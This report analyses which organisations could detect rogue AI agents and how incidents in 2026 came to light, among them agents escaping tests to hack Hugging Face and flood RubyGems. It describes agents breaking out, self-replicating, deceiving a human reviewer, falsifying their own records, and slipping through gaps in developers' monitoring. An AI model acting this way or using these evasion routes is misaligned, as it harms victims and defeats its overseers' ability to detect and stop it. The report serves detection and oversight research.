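# Who could observe rogue AI agents in the wild, and whether they would report it

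## What a rogue agent needs and whose records it would appear in

An AI agent is an AI model set up to use software tools over many steps with little or no human direction. Businesses use agents to write and test code, search the web and handle purchases. A rogue AI agent acts against the intentions of its developer (the company that trained the model) and its operator (whoever set it to work), whether or not it has left their computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

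An agent depends on computers, networks and usually accounts that others provide, and most of the businesses providing them keep records. An observer is an organisation whose ordinary work puts traces of an agent's activity in its records. Observers include model developers, cloud firms, banks, the security companies that track hackers, and intelligence agencies. If a rogue agent were running somewhere today, the rest of the world would probably learn of it only through one of them.

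The definition of "rogue" depends on what the developer and operator intended, so it covers an agent that pursues its assigned task by means neither of them wanted. Not everyone accepts the word in such cases. Scientific American quoted Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who thought the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had done what their testers asked and had cheated to do it. That fairly describes the motive, but the dispute matters little to an observer, because a break-in leaves the same log entries whether the intruder was disobedient or overzealous.

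### Which kinds of rogue activity have happened

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types that headlines tend to conflate. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out means reaching systems outside the environment the operator confined the agent to, while the model still runs on the developer's or operator's computers, so one of them can still switch it off. In a full escape, the model itself would run beyond its developer's control. In insider infiltration, an agent would work against an organisation from within. Writing on 9 October 2026, Sourbut said that the first two had already happened and called the other two hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

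A good deal of evidence supports the first half of that judgement. In a May 2026 assessment of AI use inside the leading companies, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. According to 80,000 Hours, they included an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR's own infrastructure and an Anthropic model that built a multi-step exploit to reach the open internet from a restricted environment. Testing before release does not reliably identify models that will behave this way. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment so severe.

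It is harder to say whose records would show insider infiltration. METR has also studied whether AI models could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies by getting copies of themselves running there without permission. Only the company would be well placed to see one. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards models for convincing people, by any means, that they have solved a problem. METR expects such deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", Vermes reported in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

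A self-sustaining agent would go further than any of this by running on computers its developer does not control and obtaining its own money and computing power. No confirmed case seems to have reached the press by the end of November 2026. On 31 October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated even self-replication as a future event. A month later, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorted the year's headlines into a containment failure, a misconfigured test, a problem of trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled study with a decoy. None is a self-sustaining agent. The lack of press reports is weaker evidence against such agents than it looks, because a real case would make the news only if an observer recognised and reported it.

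### The needs of a self-sustaining agent

The list of what such an agent would need comes from METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes. They asked whether agents outside human control could earn money, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and evade shutdown, and they found no decisive barrier. Their example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. A 5% share of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Buying processors is awkward for an agent because it is not a legal person, but they thought shell companies would get it past basic know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a firm verifies a customer's identity. Failing that, an agent could buy ordinary gaming graphics cards. The agents would spread themselves over many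 small hidden clusters to survive a search by the authorities.

The needs for a model, computing power and money come directly from that analysis. To get them, an agent would need network access and accounts, and at some points it might also need a person's help. Each of these needs can leave traces in somebody's records.

| Need | How an agent might meet it | Whose records it would enter |
|---|---|---|
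| A model | Paid access to a developer's model | The developer's usage logs |
| | Theft of a developer's model files | The developer's network and access logs, during the theft |
| | Download of an open-weight model | The download site's logs, with no view of later use |
| Computing power | Rental | The cloud or GPU rental firm: account, payment and usage |
| | Hijacking | The machines' owners and any security company they employ |
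| Money | Bank accounts and cards | Banks and payment processors |
| | Cryptocurrency | Public ledgers, which blockchain analytics firms study; exchanges |
| Network access | Ordinary internet connections | Network operators, attacked organisations, threat intelligence companies, possibly intelligence agencies |
| Accounts | Sign-ups under false or borrowed names | Email, software-hosting and social platforms; firms that run KYC checks |
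| Human help | Hiring, persuasion or deceit | Freelance marketplaces, messaging services, the people themselves |

Events since 2024 have made several of these needs easier to meet, and the easier routes tend to be the ones that the fewest observers can see. The change is clearest for the model. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model, and its developer sees none of that use. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported tests at Anthropic of how far such models could spread by themselves. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers configured a network of eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. They planted an AI worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) on one of them and told it to find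 the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

In a separate experiment, the team ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The setup worked, but it was slow. Nobody rents out TV boxes for this purpose, so an agent running on them would have no hosting company to notice it.

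Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux, objected that the testing software had launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. Nolan reports all three points, which limit what the worm experiment can show about break-ins. Other tests provide some of the missing evidence. In a Palisade Research study that Euronews (2026) covered in May, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba broke into computers, copied themselves and attacked further machines from the copies, although the researchers had planted the security flaws. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, put the success rate of a full attack in another laboratory study at about 37%. Agents therefore have the separate abilities when they are instructed to use them in favourable conditions, but nobody has publicly shown an agent combining them unprompted against well-maintained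 systems.

Hijacking computers also removes two of the better-organised observers in the table, rental firms and banks. CleverHans, a machine-learning security site, describes a laboratory worm that spreads through a mixed network and sends its reasoning queries from weak machines to compromised ones with powerful processors. Such an agent rents nothing, so no rental firm has it as a customer and no bank processes payments for its computing. The main observers are then the owners of the hijacked machines, who may be households.

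Network traffic is harder for a rogue agent to avoid. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). That seems right for the largest models, but it is much less reassuring for a model small enough to fit in the 60 gigabytes of combined memory in 15 television boxes. Zhou and Freeman also point out that a worm could download its model again from a public site instead of carrying it along.

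There is less evidence about how a rogue agent would meet its need for money than about its other needs. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers the skills that replication requires, including getting access to financial services, setting up copies on new machines and keeping control of a network of them. The institute simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it can. This is safe, but the simulated tests don't measure whether a real bank's fraud department would detect the agent.

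There is now evidence, though unplanned, of agents seeking accounts and human help outside the laboratory. During AISI's tests in 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped evidence of their actions, according to Fortune (2026). Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* adds that the agents tried to trick real people into inserting malware into an open-source software project.

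Even if every record survives, no single observer has all of them. A firm that rents out processors might see a new customer running them at full load around the clock, a bank might see an account that pays only for servers, and an email provider might see a mailbox that answers at all hours. Each of these has an innocent explanation, which is often correct. Together they would be much more suspicious, but someone would have to combine the records to see this.

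### From a trace to a report

That requires five steps, in order. First, a trace of the agent enters an observer's records. Second, a person or automated system at the observer notices the trace. Third, someone recognises it as the possible work of a rogue agent, which makes it a sighting. Fourth, the observer tells an outsider. Fifth, the report reaches a body that can compare it with other reports, usually called a clearinghouse in this kind of work.

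Each step has a probability that is conditional on the steps before it. The second figure, for example, is the chance that someone notices a trace given that the trace exists. The chance that one observer's evidence makes it all the way is the product of the five:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The following probabilities are illustrative, not estimates: 0.9 that the agent leaves a trace, 0.5 that an observer notices it, 0.1 that the observer recognizes what it is, 0.3 that the observer tells an outsider and 0.5 that the report reaches a clearinghouse. Multiplied together, they give a 0.00675 chance, or about 0.7%, that a report gets through, though none of the five is extremely low. If six observers each have this chance independently, the chance that at least one report gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.00675)⁶, or about 4%.

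The next table shows what happens to the 0.7% when one step improves and the other four stay as they are.

| Step | Illustrative odds | Overall chance if the step gains ten points | Overall chance if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace enters the records | 0.9 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Someone notices it | 0.5 | 0.81% | 1.35% |
| Someone recognises it | 0.1 | 1.35% | 6.75% |
| The observer tells an outsider | 0.3 | 0.90% | 2.25% |
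| The report reaches a clearinghouse | 0.5 | 0.81% | 1.35% |

Raising the weakest step by ten points, from 0.1 to 0.2, doubles the result, while raising the strongest from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by a ninth. A gain of fixed size multiplies the result by more when the starting figure is small. Doubling any step would double the result, but a step at 0.9 can't double because it can't exceed 1. This comparison leaves out cost. If raising recognition by ten points cost a hundred times as much as raising willingness to talk by ten points, the money would be better spent on willingness to talk.

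Recognizing a rogue agent is probably hard. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined data from the security company's own customers and found that some of what legitimate coding agents do looks the same as ordinary activity or the work of an intruder. So an observer has to tell an agent from a person or a simple script, and then tell a rogue agent from the many that are doing their jobs. The second task is harder, because rogue agents are presumably rare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one in 10,000 automated accounts belongs to a rogue agent, and that a detector catches half of the rogue ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million accounts, it would flag 50 rogue agents and about 10,000 legitimate accounts, so a flag would be right about one time in 200. A firm could catch more rogue agents by flagging more accounts, but its staff might then stop reading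 the flags.

The 4% figure for six observers also depends on their being independent, which they surely are not. They buy similar security products and take similar legal advice, and an agent skilled enough to pass for a human customer at one firm will probably manage it at the next. Suppose instead that either all the observers can recognise the agent, with probability 0.1, or none can. The chance that six observers catch it then falls only a little, from 4% to about 3.4%. A hundred independent observers would catch the agent about 49% of the time, but if they all share the same ability to recognise it, the chance can never exceed 10%, however many observers there are.

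One organisation's disclosure can also make others more likely to report. The others then know what to search their records for, and a firm that was afraid to report first may be willing to report second. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July 2026, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. That order of events is at least consistent with this effect.

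## Who noticed the known incidents first, and how they became public

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is the best-documented case of an outsider noticing a rogue agent. Hugging Face and the company that ran the agents both published accounts, which together show nearly day by day who knew what.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

While OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, some of its agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in.

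OpenAI described the incidents in a technical report in late August. Around 26 May, a team inside the company saw an agent posting to a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents had made the board by leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply software packages to its test machines. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board and what it meant.

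The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the internal network for ways in. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents were on the public internet again.

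Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counted the May observation and the June alert among the signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In June, the responders knew that they were looking at AI agents and which test the agents came from, but they seem to have misjudged how much it mattered. That mistake is more understandable in a hacking test, where agents are supposed to attack things and an alert about an attack may look like the test working. The case also shows that the five-step chain from a trace to a report leaves out a step. Inside a large company, a sighting has to reach someone with the authority to stop the run.

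Hugging Face was quicker to notice its break-in, which lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed two to four days after the agents first got in. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and a correlation between several alerts exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no signal reached one that quickly over that weekend.

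Hugging Face recognised that the intruder was an AI. Its log of more than 17,000 events showed actions coming from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, which pointed to an autonomous agent system. But it failed at attribution, which means working out what produced an activity and whose model it was. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into bypassing its safeguards or an open-weight model without any. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face.

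OpenAI did not make the connection at first either. On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on internal accounts. About five and a half hours after the alert, responders began shutting down ExploitGym, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. They discovered the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI went public the next day.

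| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent with disallowed internet access | 56 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym; the test continues | 24 |
| 5 July | Responders find an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | 16 |
| 11 July | The agents get into Hugging Face | 10 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
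| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | 4 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives the alert that starts its full response | 2 |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | 1 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 0 |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days after it began, and the public learned who was responsible five days later. OpenAI had first seen the behaviour 46 days before the break-in. The alert that eventually led it to discover what had happened came eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

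The last step owed a good deal to luck. The alert of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as a separate chain of events, and had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Without that attack, it is not obvious what would have led OpenAI to search its files for someone else's credentials. Hugging Face might have made the connection itself, since it had OpenAI's server name, but a familiar company's name in an attacker's traffic can also mean that the company is another victim.

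### RubyGems, May 2026

Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had caused an incident that outsiders noticed even faster but took four months to explain. On 11 May, the security company Mend.io flagged more than 120 suspicious new packages on RubyGems, the public registry of packages for the Ruby programming language. According to its own account, *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an automated monitor detected them. The response was fast partly because Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io, is also on the RubyGems security team and could remove the packages himself.

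More packages followed, and RubyGems suspended new registrations on 12 May and restored them on 16 May. Estimates of the number of junk packages vary. RubyGems counted more than 500, later investigators found over 2,000, and Mend.io reported tens of thousands from thousands of accounts. The figures may cover different sets of packages, but the last two differ at least tenfold, which is a large gap for an event in a public registry.

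Everyone who described the flood in public that week seems to have assumed a human attacker. RubyGems called it a DDoS attack, an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic, and SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* (2026) attributed it to "threat actors". Mensfeld worried that the flood could be cover for something more sophisticated, but admitted he had no proof. Mend.io concluded that "someone planned this" after noticing that many of the packages contacted British government websites.

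*GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026), from the security company Socket, was the fullest analysis at the time. It described packages that fetched pages from the websites of three London councils, wrapped them as gems and published them. Edwards took one choice of command as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and the three separate access keys as a way to keep the campaign going if RubyGems revoked one. Both readings make sense for a human attacker, but a language model that has seen a great deal of good Ruby could have written the same command, and several agents working separately might well end up with several keys.

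The explanation that a human was responsible was weakest on motive, because the council pages were already public and there was no reason to steal them. Edwards saw this problem and suggested several possibilities, including registry spam, a test of how easily the registry could be abused, and an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The scraper was close to the truth. Nobody seems to have considered an agent with a research task and restricted internet access, which could use a public registry as a roundabout way to fetch a web page.

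#### How investigators traced the flood to OpenAI

The explanation came on 11 September from three researchers at the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, credited Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded packages there. The three researchers worked from the public packages and spoke to RubyGems, but had no access to OpenAI's logs. The Wall Street Journal had the findings first, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

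Their evidence varies in strength. A detection program judged a sample of the packages to be entirely AI-generated, but it would find the same for any attacker who used an AI to write the code. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". These details suggest a link to OpenAI, but anyone could have added them, including someone who wanted to embarrass the company.

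The better evidence is a match with an earlier case. The week before, the same group had revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that the agents were its own. A smaller batch of RubyGems packages, from June, accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The link to the May packages is less direct. They accessed different files, but the files were similar in kind, and the packages shared patterns of behavior with the wiki agents, such as heavy use of one page-fetching service, which 1,397 packages mentioned. In a commentary with the same title as the investigation, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) also found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing part.

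OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information, in a statement quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The part he quoted did not address the researchers' more serious finding, that the agents had also tried to steal users' access keys.

Mend.io noticed the flood on the day it began, and the public learned its source 123 days later. The agents did little to hide, and the first package with "oai" in its name dates from 8 May. Willison quotes a comment that one agent left in its code, describing the program as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, one of the three councils. On 7 July, 66 days before the attribution, a public database of security problems listed one of the packages, "oaifetchgemugkejy", as malicious (OSV, *MAL-2026-8187*, 2026). The "oai"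 in the name was a public clue to the source, but the database lists malicious packages to warn people away from them, and for that purpose it hardly matters who wrote them.

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI knew. Kitts and colleagues understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told the community it was responsible. Willison reasoned that OpenAI either had still not found the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or had found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. He thought both possibilities were bad. The first seems at least plausible, given how long OpenAI took to connect its own alerts in July. If it is true, a developer with complete logs can overlook an attack that the trade press has reported.

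#### Whether GemStuffer was a separate event

Socket named the packages that carried the council pages "GemStuffer". On 13 May, Edwards wrote that the GemStuffer campaign appeared to overlap with the wider flood, while The Hacker News reported in *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) that it was unclear whether the two were related. By September, Kitts and colleagues were treating them as one incident.

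GemStuffer was very likely part of the flood of agent-made packages. The September list of those packages includes names such as "lambprobe4343" and "lambhgproxyoai", and Socket saw GemStuffer's scripts visit Lambeth council's website. Socket's samples also requested council calendars for January 2026, the same month that appears in the agent's comment about Southwark. Socket tracked 155 packages and package versions, while the later investigators found 2,000 or more. Counting the two as separate incidents would make detection by outsiders look more common than it has been.

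### The incidents that came out afterwards

Most of the other known cases became public after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Anthropic disclosed the first of its four break-ins on 30 July and the last on 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected its tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. This mistake may also have made the break-ins harder to notice, because staff who believed a test was cut off from the internet would have had little reason to search its logs for outside victims.

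Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins by their own models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Unlike Hugging Face, none of these victims seems to have gone public first. If so, they either didn't notice the break-ins, mistook them for ordinary hacking, or chose to keep quiet.

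In UK AISI's case, an outside bystander flagged the agent's code as malicious when the agent tried to get it into an open-source project, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). The agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes to look harmless and used a second account to back itself up. Constantin's account gives no sign that the bystander realised the code's author was an AI. The institute made the case public on 4 August, the same day OpenAI disclosed two more incidents involving its own models, one of them a break-in at a real website.

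When challenged, the suspicious contributor tried to talk the observer out of a correct suspicion, so the reply was less informative than it would normally be. Hugging Face and Mend.io did not face this difficulty because they were reading logs and packages, not questioning a contributor.

In the earliest case on the list, an automated system detected the activity first. *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's paper on training an agent model called ROME, reported that a firewall run by Alibaba's cloud business flagged traffic from the training servers. The team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They found that their own agent was responsible only after comparing the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records. The Hugging Face case was also solved by matching two sets of records, but in the ROME case a single corporate group held both sets, so nobody had to persuade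 another company to share anything.

Disclosures may have clustered after July because agents became capable enough that summer to break into systems, or because companies started to search their logs and talk about what they found. The first is probably part of the explanation, but the RubyGems flood happened in May and the ROME case came earlier still, so the timing of the incidents does not fully explain the timing of the disclosures. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted some of the other developers to come forward.

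### First observers and delays

The table gives the first known observer of each incident. "Apparently" means the observer is inferred, because the developer's own statement is the earliest known public account.

| Incident | First to notice | Did they recognise an AI? | Who made it public | When, and how long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI saw the earlier misbehaviour; Hugging Face saw the intrusion | Yes, but Hugging Face did not know whose | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July, 5 days after the break-in began; source known on 21 July, after 10 days |
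| RubyGems, including GemStuffer | Mend.io | No | RubyGems, then Kitts and colleagues | 12 May, 1 day after detection; source known on 11 September, after 123 days |
| UK AI Security Institute test | A bystander on the software project | Apparently not | The institute | 4 August |
| Two further OpenAI incidents | Apparently OpenAI | Yes, its own models | OpenAI | 4 August |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Apparently Anthropic | Yes, its own models | Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September |
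| Meta and Google | Apparently the developers | Yes, their own models | The developers, through the press | August and September |
| Alibaba's ROME | A cloud firewall | Not at first | The team that trained the model | In the team's paper |

Outsiders were good at noticing that something was wrong, which took Hugging Face days and Mend.io hours, but much worse at working out what it was. Of the three outside parties in the table who noticed an attack (Hugging Face, Mend.io and the bystander), only Hugging Face is known to have recognised an AI. It runs a platform for AI models and used language models to analyse its logs, so a hospital or a small software project would probably have done worse.

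These figures have a serious selection effect because they include only incidents that became known. An agent that floods a registry with thousands of packages is much more likely to appear in the table than one that quietly uses a single stolen password. As an illustration, if 20 noisy and 80 quiet incidents occurred, and half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones became known, the public would hear of ten noisy incidents and four quiet ones. It could not tell from these 14 cases that another 86 had occurred, and it would conclude that about 70% of incidents are noisy, when the true figure is 20%.

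The same problem affects the delays. An incident from May 2026 that takes a year to become public cannot appear in a list compiled in December 2026. The known delays are therefore biased towards shorter ones, and 123 days may not be unusually long.

Investigators kept finding incidents they were not looking for, which is some direct evidence that the public record is missing cases. While investigating the July break-in, OpenAI found that on 26 May its agents had used leaked passwords to set up programs on Hugging Face's platform that relayed the agents' internet traffic. That was seven weeks before the attack that Hugging Face disclosed, and OpenAI has no evidence that the two were connected. OpenAI also found that agents had taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on another service for storage. None of the owners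 seems to have raised an alarm before the inquiry. After the RubyGems report, Willison asked how many more incidents were still undiscovered, and nobody outside the developers can answer that.

The table also has no examples of the kind of agent that would worry people most, a self-sustaining one built on an open-weight model. In every row, the agent was running in a training run or a test, so a developer or a government institute had records of what it had done. Those records, or the operator's own confirmation, established whose agent it was. A self-sustaining agent would have no such operator. If one broke into Hugging Face, the company might well notice within days and recognise an AI again, but there might be nobody with records that could link the break-in to a particular agent.

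## What model developers can see

The company that runs a model can record more about an agent than any other observer, because all the text the model receives and produces passes through the company's computers. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the task, the history so far and the result of the last command. The model returns some reasoning and the next command.

Developers can watch this text both from customers, who use the models through apps or connect their own software to them, and from their own work, including training runs, tests and the coding agents their staff use. Most of the known incidents of 2026 came from testing, but OpenAI had put its strongest safeguards on customers' use.

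### Customers' use

When a customer's agent calls a model, the developer can log the text along with the account, the time, the network address and the payment details. Automated filters score requests for signs of misuse and block some of them, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. OpenAI's coding product also offers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky commands before the agent runs them.

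Model developers' filters mostly screen for dangerous content, such as help with hacking or weapons. A self-sustaining agent that paid for access under a false name and earned its money by writing ordinary software might never trigger one.

Developers also delete logs after a set time. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the logs it used to detect abuse by customers' software for up to 30 days, while Anthropic kept conversations it had flagged as violations for up to two years. Some business customers sign zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Filters can still check these requests in real time, and billing records remain, but nobody can later read what the agent did. Tracing an incident to a developer can take longer than 30 days. The RubyGems flood took 123 days to trace to OpenAI. If a customer's agent had caused it without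 triggering a filter, a 30-day limit would have removed the transcripts about three months before the flood was traced.

Developers do find serious misuse in this traffic. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Some security specialists were sceptical of Anthropic's claims, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, which summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic noticed an agent working mostly by itself, but the agent was hacking, which the filters look for.

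Other threat reports describe a similar range of offenders. Longterm Wiki reproduces Anthropic's announcement of an earlier report, which covered large-scale extortion with Claude Code and a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. A month later, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental malicious program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code to evade antivirus software. PROMPTFLUX is the closest of these to a rogue agent because it could call the model without a person present, but a person had designed it to do so.

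### Training and testing

OpenAI has said that one of its models reads each internal coding agent's session after it ends, including the commands and the agent's reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). In roughly its first five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own tests, and none triggered the highest level. Reviewing a session after it ends works well enough for a short coding task, but some of the agents in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face break-in, could run for days before such a review began.

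According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitors covered many of its largest training runs and a significant majority of internal coding, but not the ExploitGym evaluations in which the agents broke out. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the three weeks they spent inside the company, partly to estimate how much agent activity the system monitored in July. METR, their sponsor, apparently put the figure at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

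The gaps in monitoring are not random. If nobody monitors a whole category of test, an agent in that category can misbehave a thousand times without setting off an alert, however well the company monitors everything else. If the gaps were random, even 75% coverage would be plenty, because an agent that misbehaved in ten separate sessions would have about a one in a million chance of avoiding the monitors every time (0.25¹⁰).

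OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, use tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident and made its monitors better at catching that kind of behaviour, so the next incident will be a harder test.

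In at least one case, the monitoring worked quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that a developer can miss an incident in its own records. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. The AI agents it used for the search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses,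 and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

That search was thorough, but it covered only one kind of misconduct. The second stage might not have included an agent that did something harmful inside Anthropic's network without any sign of internet access. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models. The January case implies that Anthropic keeps at least some test transcripts for about seven months, much longer than the 30 days OpenAI keeps customers' logs.

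Anthropic has gaps in its coverage too. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how it monitors internal use, both after the fact and by blocking some actions in advance. The report also discloses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities by March, according to METR's *Updates*. Even complete logs are not fully reliable, because some agents have learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

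### Whether developers report their own models' conduct

Developers have published cases of misuse by outsiders for years, but until July 2026 they published much less about what their own agents did without permission, seemingly in part because they were not looking. Anthropic published the espionage campaign about two months after noticing it. It took about seven months to notice its own model's January break-in, then disclosed it within weeks.

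The same excuse does not apply to everything at OpenAI, where in May a team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR, an outsider they trusted, see some of what their agents had done before they were willing to announce individual cases themselves.

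Developers have since become more open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other laboratories to search their transcripts in the same way. In October, the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had gone outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. OpenAI has begun publishing reports on individual cases of misconduct, including the DNS case.

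Publication still depends on each company's judgement about which cases matter. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge. Threat reports about criminals would be a useful model in one respect, because they come out even when no victim has complained.

### What developers cannot see

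A developer can't do any of this monitoring when its open-weight model runs on someone else's computer. It also has no account to suspend and cannot withdraw the model. These limits will matter more as open-weight models improve, and OpenAI expects open-source models to soon have capabilities comparable to those of its July agents.

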